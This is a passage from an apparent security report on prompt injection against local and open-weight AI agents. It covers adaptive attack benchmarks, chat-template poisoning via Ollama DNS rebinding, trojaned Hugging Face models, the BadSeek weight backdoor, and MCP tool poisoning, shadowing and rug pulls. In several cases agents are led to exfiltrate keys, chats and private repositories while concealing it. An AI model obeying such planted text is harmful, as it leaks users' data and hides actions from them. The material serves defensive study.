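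Most benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker can revise one that fails. *IterInject* (2026) measures the difference this makes for four recent open-weight models, using software that rewrites the planted text in response to the model's behaviour. It tests each model on 248 cases.

| Model | Successes with the initial text | Successes after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 1 | 86 |
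| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5 | 150 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 162 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8 | 237 |

All four models would look nearly immune if tested only on the first version of each attack. Successful attacks needed about three versions on average. To rewrite an attack this way, the attacker has to see how the model responds. This is easier with an open-weight model because the attacker can download a copy and practise on it without any provider watching. The attacker would still have to guess which agent, tools and standing instructions the victim uses.

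CAISI found a similar pattern when it ran GLM-5.2, a later model from the developer of GLM-5.1, on its own servers. None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked it. When software tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' safeguards on and the open-weight models without any, as someone at home would run them. The comparison is therefore realistic for users, but it can't separate the effect of the models from that of the safeguards.

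### Whether a lower rate makes anyone safer

Willison doubts that these rankings matter much for security. In *The security paradox of local LLMs* (2025), an online discussion of Migdal's article of the same name, he argued that although small models are easier to trick, a motivated attacker can trick even the most powerful ones. He thinks people should assume that any model can fall to injection and rely on protections that still work when it does, such as running generated code in a sandbox. The Gray Swan participants broke every model, which supports his premise.

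CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws a different lesson from the same competition. It reports that the models differed sharply in how often attacks succeeded, and suggests that such comparisons can help people judge the risk of using each one. A lower success rate helps most against opportunistic attackers, who leave the same generic text where many agents may find it.

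Much of the planted text on the web is generic. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional sources and confirmed about 15,300 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. Most were not meant to steal data, and many were placed by site owners to identify AI bots or protect their content.

The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these injections. Small open-weight models followed the injections in 4.2% of trials, compared with 0.6% for medium-sized ones, 1.2% for large ones and 0.6% for closed models. Small models followed them most often, in 8.0% of trials, when they received the page as plain text, because that format removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. Some of the apparent resistance to injections in full web pages occurred because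 the pages were too long for some models to process. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't show how often an agent would take a harmful action.

A simple calculation shows why both sides are partly right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to two success rates from the Gray Swan competition.

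| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 4.8% (Kimi K2) | 38.9% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one does not affect the others. But text that has failed once against a model will often fail again, so sending it a hundred times is less likely to work than the table's figures suggest. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than those figures. The competition rates are also higher than most attackers could expect, because participants could see the conversation before writing their text.

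In Willison's case, where a persistent attacker has a single target, the important figure is the chance of at least one success, which approaches certainty for both models. When untailored text reaches many people, the expected number of successes matters more. This is *n* × *p*, even if the attempts aren't independent. At these rates, 1,000 encounters would lead to about 5 successes with Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 with Kimi K2. Choosing the more resistant model would prevent most of that harm, but giving an agent passwords and unrestricted network access would still be unsafe.

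### Adding a detector

Someone running a model locally can replace part of a provider's monitoring with a detector, usually a smaller model that checks incoming text for injections before the main model reads it. The detector can run on the same machine, which keeps the text private, but it uses memory and adds delay. Willison's objection that a filter is not good enough if it misses a few attacks also applies to detectors, and tests have found other problems with them.

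Nguyen and colleagues tested two downloadable guard models on a deliberately difficult part of *INFUSE*, where attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence. Qwen Guard lowered the success rate to 43.8% and Llama Guard to 44.0%. Both are designed to recognise unsafe content in conversations, so they may not flag an ordinary-looking instruction to upload a file.

Detectors trained specifically on injections can instead block too much. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed in *AgentDyn* that earlier benchmarks contained few legitimate instructions in outside material, so a defence could score well by blocking every instruction it found. Real web pages contain many useful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying. *AgentDyn* has 60 longer tasks, each with at least one helpful instruction that the agent must read to finish. On these tasks, two detectors, ProtectAI and PIGuard,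 blocked so much that task success fell almost to zero. A third, PromptGuard2, did not stop enough attacks.

A simpler measure is to add a warning about injected commands to the agent's standing instructions. In *INFUSE* this worked better than either guard model, lowering attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. Marking where each piece of outside text begins and ends lowered it to 25.7%. With the warning, GPT-4o-mini finished more of its tasks, but Gemma-3-12B's task success fell by 16.9 percentage points. These results come from 20 attacks in the benchmark's existing set, so they do not show how well the warning would work against an attack written to get around it. Li and colleagues also found that neither marking outside text nor repeating the user's request after each tool result gave enough protection on their tasks.

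Migdal suggests having a small model check generated code for dangerous commands. That model would never receive the planted text, so the attacker would have less opportunity to mislead it. Migdal did not report testing the idea.

### Training a model to resist

In adversarial training, developers show a model examples of injections and train it to keep following the user's request. The resulting resistance is part of the downloaded file, so it doesn't require a second program. Meta SecAlign, for example, is a downloadable version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that Meta trained this way.

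Participants in Gray Swan's competition also broke SecAlign. The competition did not include the ordinary Llama 3.3, so its results can't show how much the training helped. Training can also be too narrow. In *RIPA*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted text that openly told them to ignore their instructions, but they always followed text formatted to look like part of the system's own input. The test covered only five models, but it suggests that a model can learn to recognise familiar wording without learning whose instructions to follow.

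Local users also have to keep this protection up to date themselves. When researchers discover a new kind of attack, a cloud provider can retrain its model or adjust its filters for every customer at once, but a downloaded model stays the same until the user replaces it.

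## Attacks on the model server and the model file

Training a model to ignore instructions in documents doesn't protect against an attacker who can change the model itself or read the model server's memory. In 2026 researchers found ways to do both through Ollama. Others found hidden instructions or malware in model files on Hugging Face.

### How outsiders can reach a local server

Like many model servers, Ollama has no login by default, so any program that can connect to it can run prompts, list the installed models, and replace or delete them. This is convenient on a single machine, because a chat application and a coding agent can share the server without the user setting up a password in each. It also seems safe, because the server normally accepts connections only at the loopback address. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes the missing login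 as documented behaviour rather than a bug, which leaves users to add one if anyone else can reach the server.

The loopback address keeps out other machines but not other programs on the same machine, including the web browser. Code in a web page runs on the visitor's computer and can try to send requests to 127.0.0.1. The browser's same-origin policy normally stops a page from reading responses from other sites. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) describes two checks that Ollama adds. One looks at which website a request came from, and the other rejects requests whose host name doesn't belong to the local machine.

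The host name check protects against an attack called DNS rebinding. DNS is the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. The attacker sets up a domain that first leads to the attacker's server, which delivers a web page. The attacker then changes the DNS record so that the same name leads to the visitor's machine. Browsers identify a site by its name rather than its numerical address, so the browser treats the page and the local server as one site and lets the page read the server's responses. A server that checks the host name can refuse these requests, because they still carry the attacker's domain.

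Ollama added the check after a 2024 disclosure of this attack, The Hacker News reported in *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026). Some browsers now also restrict requests from websites to local addresses. But GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* notes that gaps remain and that the result of an attack depends heavily on the browser and operating system, so a local server still needs its own protection.

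Setting Ollama's listening address to 0.0.0.0 makes the server accept connections on every network interface, so other machines can connect to it directly. People do this to use a model from a second computer or from inside a container, but it also lets a guest on the same office network use the server without a web page. Ollama also skips the host name check whenever it listens beyond the loopback address.

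### How NemoClaw exposed its model server

NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026 as a safer way to run agents such as OpenClaw (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model*, 2026). NemoClaw puts the agent in a sandbox called OpenShell, and the user can choose a local model in Ollama.

OpenShell runs in a container with its own loopback address, so an agent inside it can't reach Ollama at the computer's 127.0.0.1. NemoClaw solved this by starting Ollama on 0.0.0.0. Ollama suggested the same setting in its instructions for using NemoClaw in a container or in WSL2, the Linux environment within Windows. But the installer told users that Ollama was on "localhost", a name for the loopback address, so they had little reason to suspect that the server was open to the network.

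On 25 August 2026 Itach and Luz, researchers at the security company Oasis Security, disclosed that a single visit to a web page could give an attacker control of the Ollama server through DNS rebinding. The 0.0.0.0 setting had turned off the host name check. The remaining check compared the website the request came from with the host name it was addressed to. Both were the attacker's domain, so the server accepted the request.

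### Why the change to the model persisted

With access to the server, the researchers could have deleted models or used the victim's graphics card, but they considered the ability to change the model's chat template more serious. Ollama uses this template to join the messages and their role markers into one text, and the template can also contain ordinary sentences.

Itach and Luz had first considered storing a hidden system prompt, or set of standing instructions, with the model. This works when a person chats with Ollama directly, but OpenClaw sends its own system prompt, which replaces the stored one. The template applies after the agent has sent its messages, so by changing it they could add their text to whatever system prompt the agent supplied, while leaving the rest of the template as it was.

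The change persisted because Ollama stores the template with the model, separately from any conversation. Starting a new chat clears the messages but not the template, and NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that restarting or reloading the model doesn't remove the change either. The change affects every program that uses that copy of the model. Replacing that copy with a clean one should remove the instruction, but the attacker could plant it again if the server remained open.

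This is still prompt injection, but several defences against injected documents would miss it. A detector that scans web pages and tool results before the agent sends them to the server would find nothing, because the server adds the text later. Training a model to distrust tool results wouldn't help much either, since the planted text arrives in the system prompt, which models learn to follow.

Ollama lets users display a model's template, so a user can find the added text by comparing the template with the publisher's version. The attack itself used this feature to read the original template. Few people would think to look, because the model's name and size stay the same. Itach and Luz write that the client cannot detect the change, which is true of an agent that only sends messages and receives answers.

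In the demonstration, the researchers asked the agent the same question before and after the attack, and the second answer contained a harmless marker they had planted. They did not show the agent stealing data or writing insecure code. Whether an attacker could make it do either would depend on the model, the instruction and the agent's permissions. The sandbox would still reduce damage to the computer, but it would not prevent misuse of a code repository or cloud account that the user had given the agent access to.

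### Severity and fixes

NVIDIA rated the vulnerability, published under the identifier CVE-2026-65105, as high severity, with a score of 8.1 out of 10. The rating is narrower than the demonstration. According to stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), it assumes an attacker on a neighbouring network and counts the loss of confidentiality and availability, but no effect on integrity, such as tampering with a model. Including a high impact on integrity would raise the score to 8.8 under the standard formula, still within the "high" range.

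The published version numbers are also inconsistent. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's bulletin lists version 0.0.25 for Linux as both affected and fixed. Luz told The Hacker News that the fix for macOS and Linux came in 0.0.35. A user running 0.0.35 or later has the fix under either account.

| Where Ollama runs | Status at disclosure, August 2026 | NVIDIA's setup guide, late November 2026 |
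|---|---|---|
| Linux | Fixed in 0.0.25 according to NVIDIA, 0.0.35 according to Luz | Loopback only, with a password-protected proxy |
| macOS | Fixed in 0.0.35 according to Luz | Loopback only, with a password-protected proxy |
| Windows, with NemoClaw in WSL | No fix according to Luz, only a warning | Loopback only, with a test before use |

On Linux and macOS, Ollama now listens only on the loopback address, and the sandbox reaches it through a proxy, a program that passes requests on. The proxy requires a randomly generated token. NVIDIA's *Set Up Ollama* explains that the sandbox software adds this token to the agent's requests as they leave, so the agent never holds it and cannot be tricked into revealing it.

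Securing Ollama took longer on Windows. NVIDIA's earlier guide, *Use a Local Inference Server*, describes an installation that opened Ollama to every interface on the Windows side. The newer guide advises against this. NemoClaw now also sends Ollama a test request with an untrusted host name and does not use the server if Ollama accepts the request. This is a better safeguard than reading the configuration because it tests whether the protection works.

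The Hacker News reported no known exploitation as of 25 August, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026) shows that the vulnerability was not in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. This is only mildly reassuring, because a victim would have seen nothing unusual. Luz said the researchers had tested the full attack on macOS with Firefox, so its reliability on other systems and browsers is less certain.

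### Bleeding Llama, a leak from the server's memory

Data can also leak from a model server without any planted instructions. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (May 2026) disclosed CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in the part of Ollama that creates a model from an uploaded file. The file includes a figure for how much data it contains. Ollama did not check this figure, so if it was too large, the server read past the end of the data into neighbouring memory and saved what it read in the new model. An attacker could then have the server upload that model to an outside address.

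The memory could contain users' prompts, conversations and system prompts. It could also contain environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts and often include passwords and access keys. If a coding agent used the server, the memory might also contain files the agent had read. The attack needed only three requests and no login, and, as with hostile code, it worked regardless of how well the model resisted injection.

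Cyera gave the flaw a severity score of 9.1 and estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, some of which already had the fix. In its advisory, Cyera tells users to install the fix but doesn't give a version number. NewMaxx identifies it as Ollama 0.17.1, released on 25 February 2026, about ten weeks before the disclosure. The release notes did not mark it as a security update, so many people had no particular reason to install it.

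Cyera also writes that Ollama listens on all interfaces by default, but NewMaxx and Itach and Luz all say it listens on the loopback address. The people who ran the servers in Cyera's count probably exposed them. NewMaxx lists common ways this happens, including containers that forward the port to the network and tunnels that someone opened for a demonstration and forgot to close.

By 10 May nobody had publicly confirmed an attack using the flaw, but the server records no error during an attack, so its owner can't rule out a leak by checking for errors. NewMaxx advises anyone whose server was reachable before the update to replace every password and key the server could have held in memory, and to check network logs for models uploaded to unfamiliar addresses. It is unclear whether version 0.17.1 fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2026-5757, which another researcher found in the same part of Ollama.

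### Closing off the server

NewMaxx recommends restricting access to a server before updating it, because an update fixes known flaws but doesn't add a login. Anyone who can connect can still replace models or use the hardware. Keeping Ollama on 127.0.0.1 is enough for most people who use it on one machine. The operating system can list the addresses a program is listening on, and this list is more reliable than an installer's message, as the NemoClaw case showed.

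People who need access from other machines can leave Ollama on the loopback address and put a proxy with a login in front of it. A firewall can restrict which machines may connect. These measures protect against strangers, but not against a program that has permission to use the server.

Updates are necessary even on a server that only local programs can reach, since one of those programs could exploit a flaw. But researchers at Striga and CERT Polska, the Polish national computer emergency team, found that Ollama's automatic updater on Windows did not verify the signature on a downloaded update. Someone who could interfere with the download could install a program that ran at every login. No fix had been published by 10 May 2026. Until there was one, NewMaxx recommended turning off automatic downloads and removing Ollama from the programs that start at login. Users who do this have to install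 new versions themselves.

### Instructions and malware in downloaded models

A downloaded model can be harmful even if nobody attacks the server. In GGUF, the file format that Ollama commonly uses, a model file includes a chat template as well as the trained weights. Whoever publishes the file can therefore plant instructions in the template, where Itach and Luz planted theirs, without access to anyone's machine.

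In November 2026, researchers at malspark found five such models after scanning all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that people had downloaded them 2,428 times. The publishers advertised all five as "uncensored", meaning altered to refuse fewer requests. Three came from one account and had templates containing instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed a certain common phrase.

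The other two models, from a second account, had a remote access trojan (a program that lets an outsider control the computer) attached to the end of their files. Loading a model did not start the trojan, because model servers never read that part of the file. A template added on 26 November made the model begin every reply with a command to unpack and run the trojan. It stayed inactive unless an agent or a person ran that command.

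The download count overstates the number of victims. Anyone who downloaded either trojan model before 26 November received the malware but not the template that triggered it. Someone who only chatted with a model could ignore the strange command. Five models is a tiny share of 3.27 million repositories, though a scan can miss methods it was not designed to find.

Users can check for this kind of attack because a template is readable text. A normal template consists mostly of markers, role names and rules for presenting tools. Some also contain a default system prompt, so an ordinary sentence is not suspicious in itself, but a web address or a command to run deserves attention. It is best to compare the template with the one published by the model's original developer.

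Some older file formats are more dangerous because opening the file can run code. The best known is pickle, a general way of saving data in the Python programming language. An attacker can put instructions in a pickle file that Python carries out while loading it. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the use of such formats in machine learning has made this kind of attack fairly common.

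The remedy is to use a format that stores only data. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed for this purpose, holds the model's numbers and a short description of them. GGUF is also a data format. Neither guarantees safety. The program that reads the file can have flaws, as Bleeding Llama showed, and a GGUF file can contain a malicious template. Some models come with separate program code, which users should treat like any other software from the same publisher.

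### Backdoors in the model's numbers

The numbers in a model file can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a demonstration based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. When asked to write a web page, BadSeek added a link to a script on a domain chosen by its creator. When asked to identify fraudulent emails, it classified any message from that domain as safe.

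A language model processes text in a series of layers, each using the output of the one before. BadSeek's creator retrained only the first layer, so that its output was roughly what it would have been if the system prompt had also asked for the backdoor. The later layers then processed the text as if it contained that instruction, though it did not. The training used fewer than 100 example system prompts and took 30 minutes on one graphics card. The file format and the program that ran the model were unchanged, so a malware scan of either would have found nothing wrong.

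This kind of backdoor is much harder to find than a malicious template, because nobody can read a model's numbers as instructions. Comparing BadSeek with the original Qwen model shows that some numbers differ, but not how those differences affect the model's behavior. A publisher could explain them as a small improvement or a side effect of compressing the model. The comparison also requires a clean original, which doesn't exist if the original developer planted the backdoor.

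*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* considers several other checks and finds none of them reliable:

- Testing the model with many prompts can miss a backdoor that responds only to a particular system prompt.
- Asking the model for its instructions did expose BadSeek, but its creator expects that further training could teach a model to hide them.
- Reviewing the code that the model writes may not catch something as small as one wrong letter in a package name, and developers often run code before anyone reviews it.

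BadSeek shows that making a backdoor takes few resources. It does not show that popular models contain one, and its creator did not claim to know whether any did. The risk depends on what people do with the output. A backdoored model that only summarises letters has few ways to cause harm, while one that writes software could put a weakness into a product used by thousands of people.

Since inspection is unreliable, the choice of publisher matters more. Downloading a model from the original developer's account avoids changes made by strangers, such as those in the five "uncensored" models, but it still requires trusting the developer.

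A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different code. It can confirm that a download matches the file the publisher intended. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installation on Linux, for example, runs a downloaded Ollama installer only if its checksum matches the expected value. A checksum can't show whether the original file was safe, because a malicious model would match the checksum its own publisher provided. It is more useful for detecting later changes. Someone who had checked one of the trojan models in early November and recorded its checksum would have noticed that the file had changed on the 26th, and could have read the new template before using it.

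## Instructions hidden in MCP tool descriptions and results

Even a model with clean weights and a clean template receives text from every MCP server the user connects. The server's developer writes some of this text, and the rest comes from whoever wrote the messages, posts or files that the server passes on. Researchers have used both kinds of text to get private data out of agents. They rarely had to break into anything, because the agent already had permission for every action they needed.

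### Text that arrives before any tool runs

Tool descriptions enter the context as soon as an application connects to an MCP server. *Jumping the line*, by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that a server can therefore influence the model before anyone uses its tools. Approval prompts don't help at this stage, because the model hasn't requested a tool call yet.

The researchers tested this with a malicious tool whose description contained instructions about running commands. In Anthropic's Claude Desktop and the other applications they tried, the model followed those instructions when it used other tools, removing the protection on the user's home folder without the malicious tool having to run.

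Servers can also affect each other this way. Model Context Protocol keeps their connections separate, but the model receives text from all of them together.

Suppose a user connects a weather server and an email server. The weather server can't send requests to the email server, but its tool description can contain instructions about email. If the model follows them, the application sends the email server a normal-looking call, which the email server can't trace to the weather server.

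Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) catalogued 31 kinds of attack on MCP systems in *MCPXKIT*. They found that a malicious tool could affect other tools through the shared context, and that models often relied on a tool's description even when it didn't match what the tool did.

Researchers use several overlapping terms for these attacks, depending on where the instructions are, when they appear and whose tool they affect.

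| Term | What happens | Who writes the instructions | Published demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | A tool's definition contains hidden instructions | The server's author | An adding tool that collected login keys |
| Poisoned tool result | The data a tool returns contains instructions | The server's author, or a stranger whose text an honest server passes on | A GitHub issue that exposed private projects |
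| Rug pull | A definition changes after the user has approved it | The server's author | A trivia tool that exposed WhatsApp chats |
| Shadowing | One server's definition changes how the model uses another server's tool | The author of the first server | An adding tool that redirected emails |

Invariant Labs published all four demonstrations in April and May 2025. The company sells security software for agents, so it benefits when people worry about such attacks. It described its set-ups in enough detail for others to check them, but gave no success rates.

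### An adding tool that collected keys

The first demonstration, in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers connected it to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool also had a text parameter that addition doesn't need, and the tool's description contained instructions to fill this parameter with the contents of private files.

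When the user asked for a sum, the agent read two files and passed their contents to the malicious server. One held the settings for the user's MCP servers, which often include passwords for the services those servers connect to. The other was an SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers.

Little of this would have looked odd to the user, because an adding tool is meant for sums and coding agents routinely read files. The hidden instructions also told the model to conceal what it was doing. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed only a short summary, and even the expanded view left out the key. Displaying the whole call would have given the user a chance to stop it.

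Guo and colleagues found that agents could carry out file operations without confirmation but typically needed approval to run code, so attacks that only read or changed files were more likely to succeed.

A poisoned description can also stay inactive until the conversation contains something worth stealing. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a tool whose description made the model forward the whole conversation once the user typed a common phrase. An attacker could instead choose a trigger that resembles a password or an internal project name. Someone who briefly tested the tool before using it for real work might see nothing wrong.

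### A trusted email tool with the wrong recipient

For its shadowing demonstration, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that again offered only an adding tool. That tool's description contained instructions about the email tool. When the user asked the agent to send an email, the agent addressed it to the researchers instead of the recipient the user had named. The agent didn't mention the change, which was visible only in the parameters of the tool call.

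Checking the email server would have revealed nothing, because it worked correctly and sent the message to the address it received. The record of tool calls would not have helped much either, because it listed a trusted tool doing its normal job and the malicious server did not appear in it.

Shadowing is different from impersonation, in which a malicious tool takes the place of a real one. For example, if two servers each offer a tool called "search", a call meant for one could reach the other. Model Context Protocol recommends that applications distinguish such tools, perhaps by adding a server identifier to each tool's name. It also advises against relying on the name a server gives itself, since another server can use the same one. These precautions make sure that a call reaches the right server, but they don't prevent shadowing, in which the right server receives a call with contents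 the user didn't choose.

### WhatsApp: a definition that changed after approval

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that combines shadowing with a rug pull. The user had connected an agent to a WhatsApp server that could read and send messages from a personal account, and had also approved a second server that offered a fact of the day.

The second server's tool had a harmless description the first time the server ran. From the next launch onwards, the description contained instructions about sending WhatsApp messages. Some applications show a tool's description when the user installs it, but according to Invariant Labs, these applications did not tell users about later changes.

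When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the agent sent it to the researchers' number and added the user's chat history. Invariant Labs says it could obtain the entire history, provided it was in the agent's context, so this message could not expose chats the agent had not yet fetched. The data left through WhatsApp, so a network rule that allowed WhatsApp would not have stopped it, and encryption didn't help because the attacker was the recipient.

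The user had to confirm the message before it went out. The dialog showed what looked like a one-word greeting and a phone number, which is hard to check for someone who knows contacts by name. The stolen text was far to the right of the greeting, out of view, and Cursor hid the scrollbar that would have hinted at it. The fact tool never ran, so the user never had to approve it. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have prevented the theft, since the attack used only the server's description.

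The NSA included this case in its May 2026 guidance on MCP. Its explanation of the leak is much the same as Invariant Labs': the application was connected to both servers, and the malicious server's descriptions changed how it behaved. But the NSA writes that the data left without user notice or approval, while Invariant Labs reports that Cursor and Claude Desktop always asked for confirmation. Adding a confirmation prompt might have been enough if the application had not asked, but because it did, the prompt has to show the full message and make the recipient recognisable.

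The agency's wider criticism, which fits the rug pull well, is that a server the user already trusts can often change what it does or what data it uses without new approval, and that users often don't learn of the change.

Two days after publishing the demonstration, Invariant Labs added a second experiment without a malicious server. The researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message that contained instructions. When the agent listed the user's chats, the WhatsApp server, working as intended, returned the message in the tool result. The message entered the agent's context, and the agent leaked the user's contacts.

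The researchers found this version somewhat harder and had to adapt their text to the format of the result. They suggest that training may lead models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. If so, an attacker who gets a user to connect a malicious server has an advantage over one who can only send a message, but the experiment was too small to measure that advantage.

### GitHub: an honest server and a hostile issue

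The GitHub case also needed no malicious server. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs set up a demonstration account with one public project (a simple game) and several private ones. They connected GitHub's official MCP server to Claude Desktop, which used Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's newest models. The server could read all of these projects and propose changes to them.

The researchers posted a hostile issue on the public project. The user then asked the agent to look at the project's open issues. The agent read the hostile one and opened the private projects. It then put details of those projects, the fictional user's salary and the user's plan to move to South America into a pull request on the public project, where anyone could read them.

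The user had asked for the issues, so the agent was expected to read them. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* shows that the hostile issue looked like a friendly suggestion to give the project's author more recognition. Opening other projects and preparing a pull request are also normal work for a coding agent. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

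No tool in the demonstration was malicious or compromised. The official GitHub server accurately returned an issue that a stranger had written. The NSA attributes the leak to the blanket access that users give the server, which it says let malicious or compromised tools read private projects and publish their contents. A narrower token would have kept the private projects out of reach, but readers who conclude from the NSA's description that a trustworthy server is enough would still be exposed to the attack.

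Invariant Labs argues that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server's code. It recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that its own product can enforce. This limit would have stopped the demonstrated attack, since the agent had to go from the public repository to the private ones. It would also hinder ordinary work that involves several repositories.

GitHub has since restricted some of the ways data can leak. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that its remote MCP server would check tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The check can catch a password before it is posted in a public issue, but it would probably not have recognised a salary or a plan to move abroad. GitHub's system for automated agent workflows goes further. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it runs the MCP server in read-only mode and sends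 any changes through a separate job with its own permissions. The part that reads strangers' text therefore can't publish anything directly.

### A weather server and a bank account

*Trivial Trojans* (Croce and South, 2025) examines how much skill a cross-server theft requires. Croce and South added fewer than 25 lines of code to the example weather server in MCP's official documentation. The set-up took under two hours and cost nothing.

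They connected the altered server to Claude Desktop, along with a separate server for one author's account at Monzo, a British bank. This time the instructions were in a prompt template, a ready-made request that an MCP server offers for the user to select, rather than in a tool description. The weather server's template presented the user's finances as relevant to personalised weather advice.

When the author selected the template, the model called the bank server to get the account balance. It then passed the balance, £1,469.36, to a second tool on the weather server, which sent it to an outside website along with the author's location and the time. The weather server had no login for the bank, so it could not have requested the balance from Monzo itself.

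Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before each call, including the last, and the author running the demonstration accepted every time. Croce and South assume that an ordinary user would do the same, which is the weakest part of their argument. A person who only wanted a forecast might well wonder why it required a bank balance, and they acknowledge that a careful user might object to sending data to an outside site. They have no success rate because they ran only one demonstration, on an account whose owner knew what would happen. The victim would also need a bank server with a valid login, and Croce and South note that Monzo's logins expired after 30 hours.

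The demonstration is better evidence of how easy such a server is to make. An attacker who can make one in an afternoon can still benefit even if most people refuse.

### How often malicious servers succeed

*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often attacks by malicious MCP servers succeed. The researchers built 12 malicious servers, each attacking through a different part of an MCP server, and installed them one at a time in Claude Desktop, Cursor and a simple agent built with the fast-agent framework. They tested ten combinations of these applications with five cloud models. They ran each attack 15 times in every combination where the application supported the feature involved, starting a new conversation each time. A trial counted as a success if the server achieved its intended effect without the application or the model stopping it.

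The server with a poisoned tool definition succeeded in 89.3% of trials on average. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not test.

| Model | Claude Desktop | Cursor | fast-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | – | 0% | 100% |
| o3 | – | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 93.3% | 100% |

GPT-4o's two results differ because the two applications give it different system prompts. When the researchers replaced fast-agent's short prompt with Cursor's, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 100% to 6.7%, or one trial in 15. Cursor's prompt protected the other models much less, and they followed the poisoned definition in nearly every trial.

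The server with poisoned tool results succeeded in every trial in all ten combinations. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to applications passing results to the model unfiltered and models relaying malicious content to the user. The rate isn't directly comparable with the lower one for poisoned definitions, because the two attacks had different goals, and getting a model to repeat a misleading statement is easier than getting it to steal a file. For the same reason, it doesn't necessarily contradict Invariant Labs' impression that results are harder to exploit.

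A third server, whose name and description were written to make it look trustworthy, succeeded 94% of the time. Several others also reached 100%, but they relied on harmful code or launch settings, so their results don't show how easily a model is deceived.

The small number of trials limits the precision of these percentages. An attack that works 82% of the time would still succeed in all 15 trials about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The larger limitation is that each category had only one test server, so a different poisoned definition might have done much better or worse. The researchers also tested each server alone, so the study doesn't measure shadowing.

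The MCPTox benchmark, which has far more test cases, found an average attack success rate of 36.5% for poisoned descriptions, much lower than Zhao and colleagues' average. Its rates for local models varied so widely that neither average reliably predicts the rate for a particular model.

Newer tests are inconclusive. SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning* mentions a January 2026 paper in which automatically generated tool-poisoning attacks succeeded up to 84.2% of the time across 12 agents, though the average may have been far lower. For poisoned results, the INFUSE benchmark is the closest match to a local set-up, because it used files and terminal output, which an agent receives in much the same way as MCP results. INFUSE did not test tool descriptions.

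### How much of this is the protocol's fault

Trail of Bits calls the problem an architectural flaw. MCP's safety principles imply that a tool can do harm only when it is called, and that separate connections limit the damage from a malicious server. Text in a tool description gets around both protections. Croce and South add that the protocol recommends approval prompts but does not require them, and that users have no easy way to block access to a sensitive server. They propose making each server declare at installation which other servers' tools it needs, letting users restrict access to sensitive servers, and adding signatures that identify a server's publisher. The NSA also criticises MCP for providing no way to isolate services that handle different kinds of data.

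Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, disagrees about the cause. He argues that the same vulnerability exists whenever a model with tools reads untrusted text, with or without MCP. The GitHub case and the second WhatsApp experiment support him. Both attacks needed only a non-malicious server and a message from a stranger. An agent with a built-in GitHub connection would have read the same issue.

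Willison points out that applications could prevent rug pulls by showing users each tool's description and alerting them when it changes. He also advises developers to treat the specification's recommendations on human approval as requirements.

*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), written by people who work on the protocol, takes a position between these two. It discusses the labels a server can use to describe a tool, for example as read-only or destructive. A malicious server can label its tools falsely, so the specification requires applications to distrust these labels unless they trust the server. The article, published on the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), calls risk "a property of the session, not of any single server". It accepts that dangerous combinations of tools exist without MCP, but also that MCP makes them easier to assemble.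 A proposal for labels covering trust and sensitivity was still a draft in spring 2026, according to a working document from Model Context Protocol (2026).

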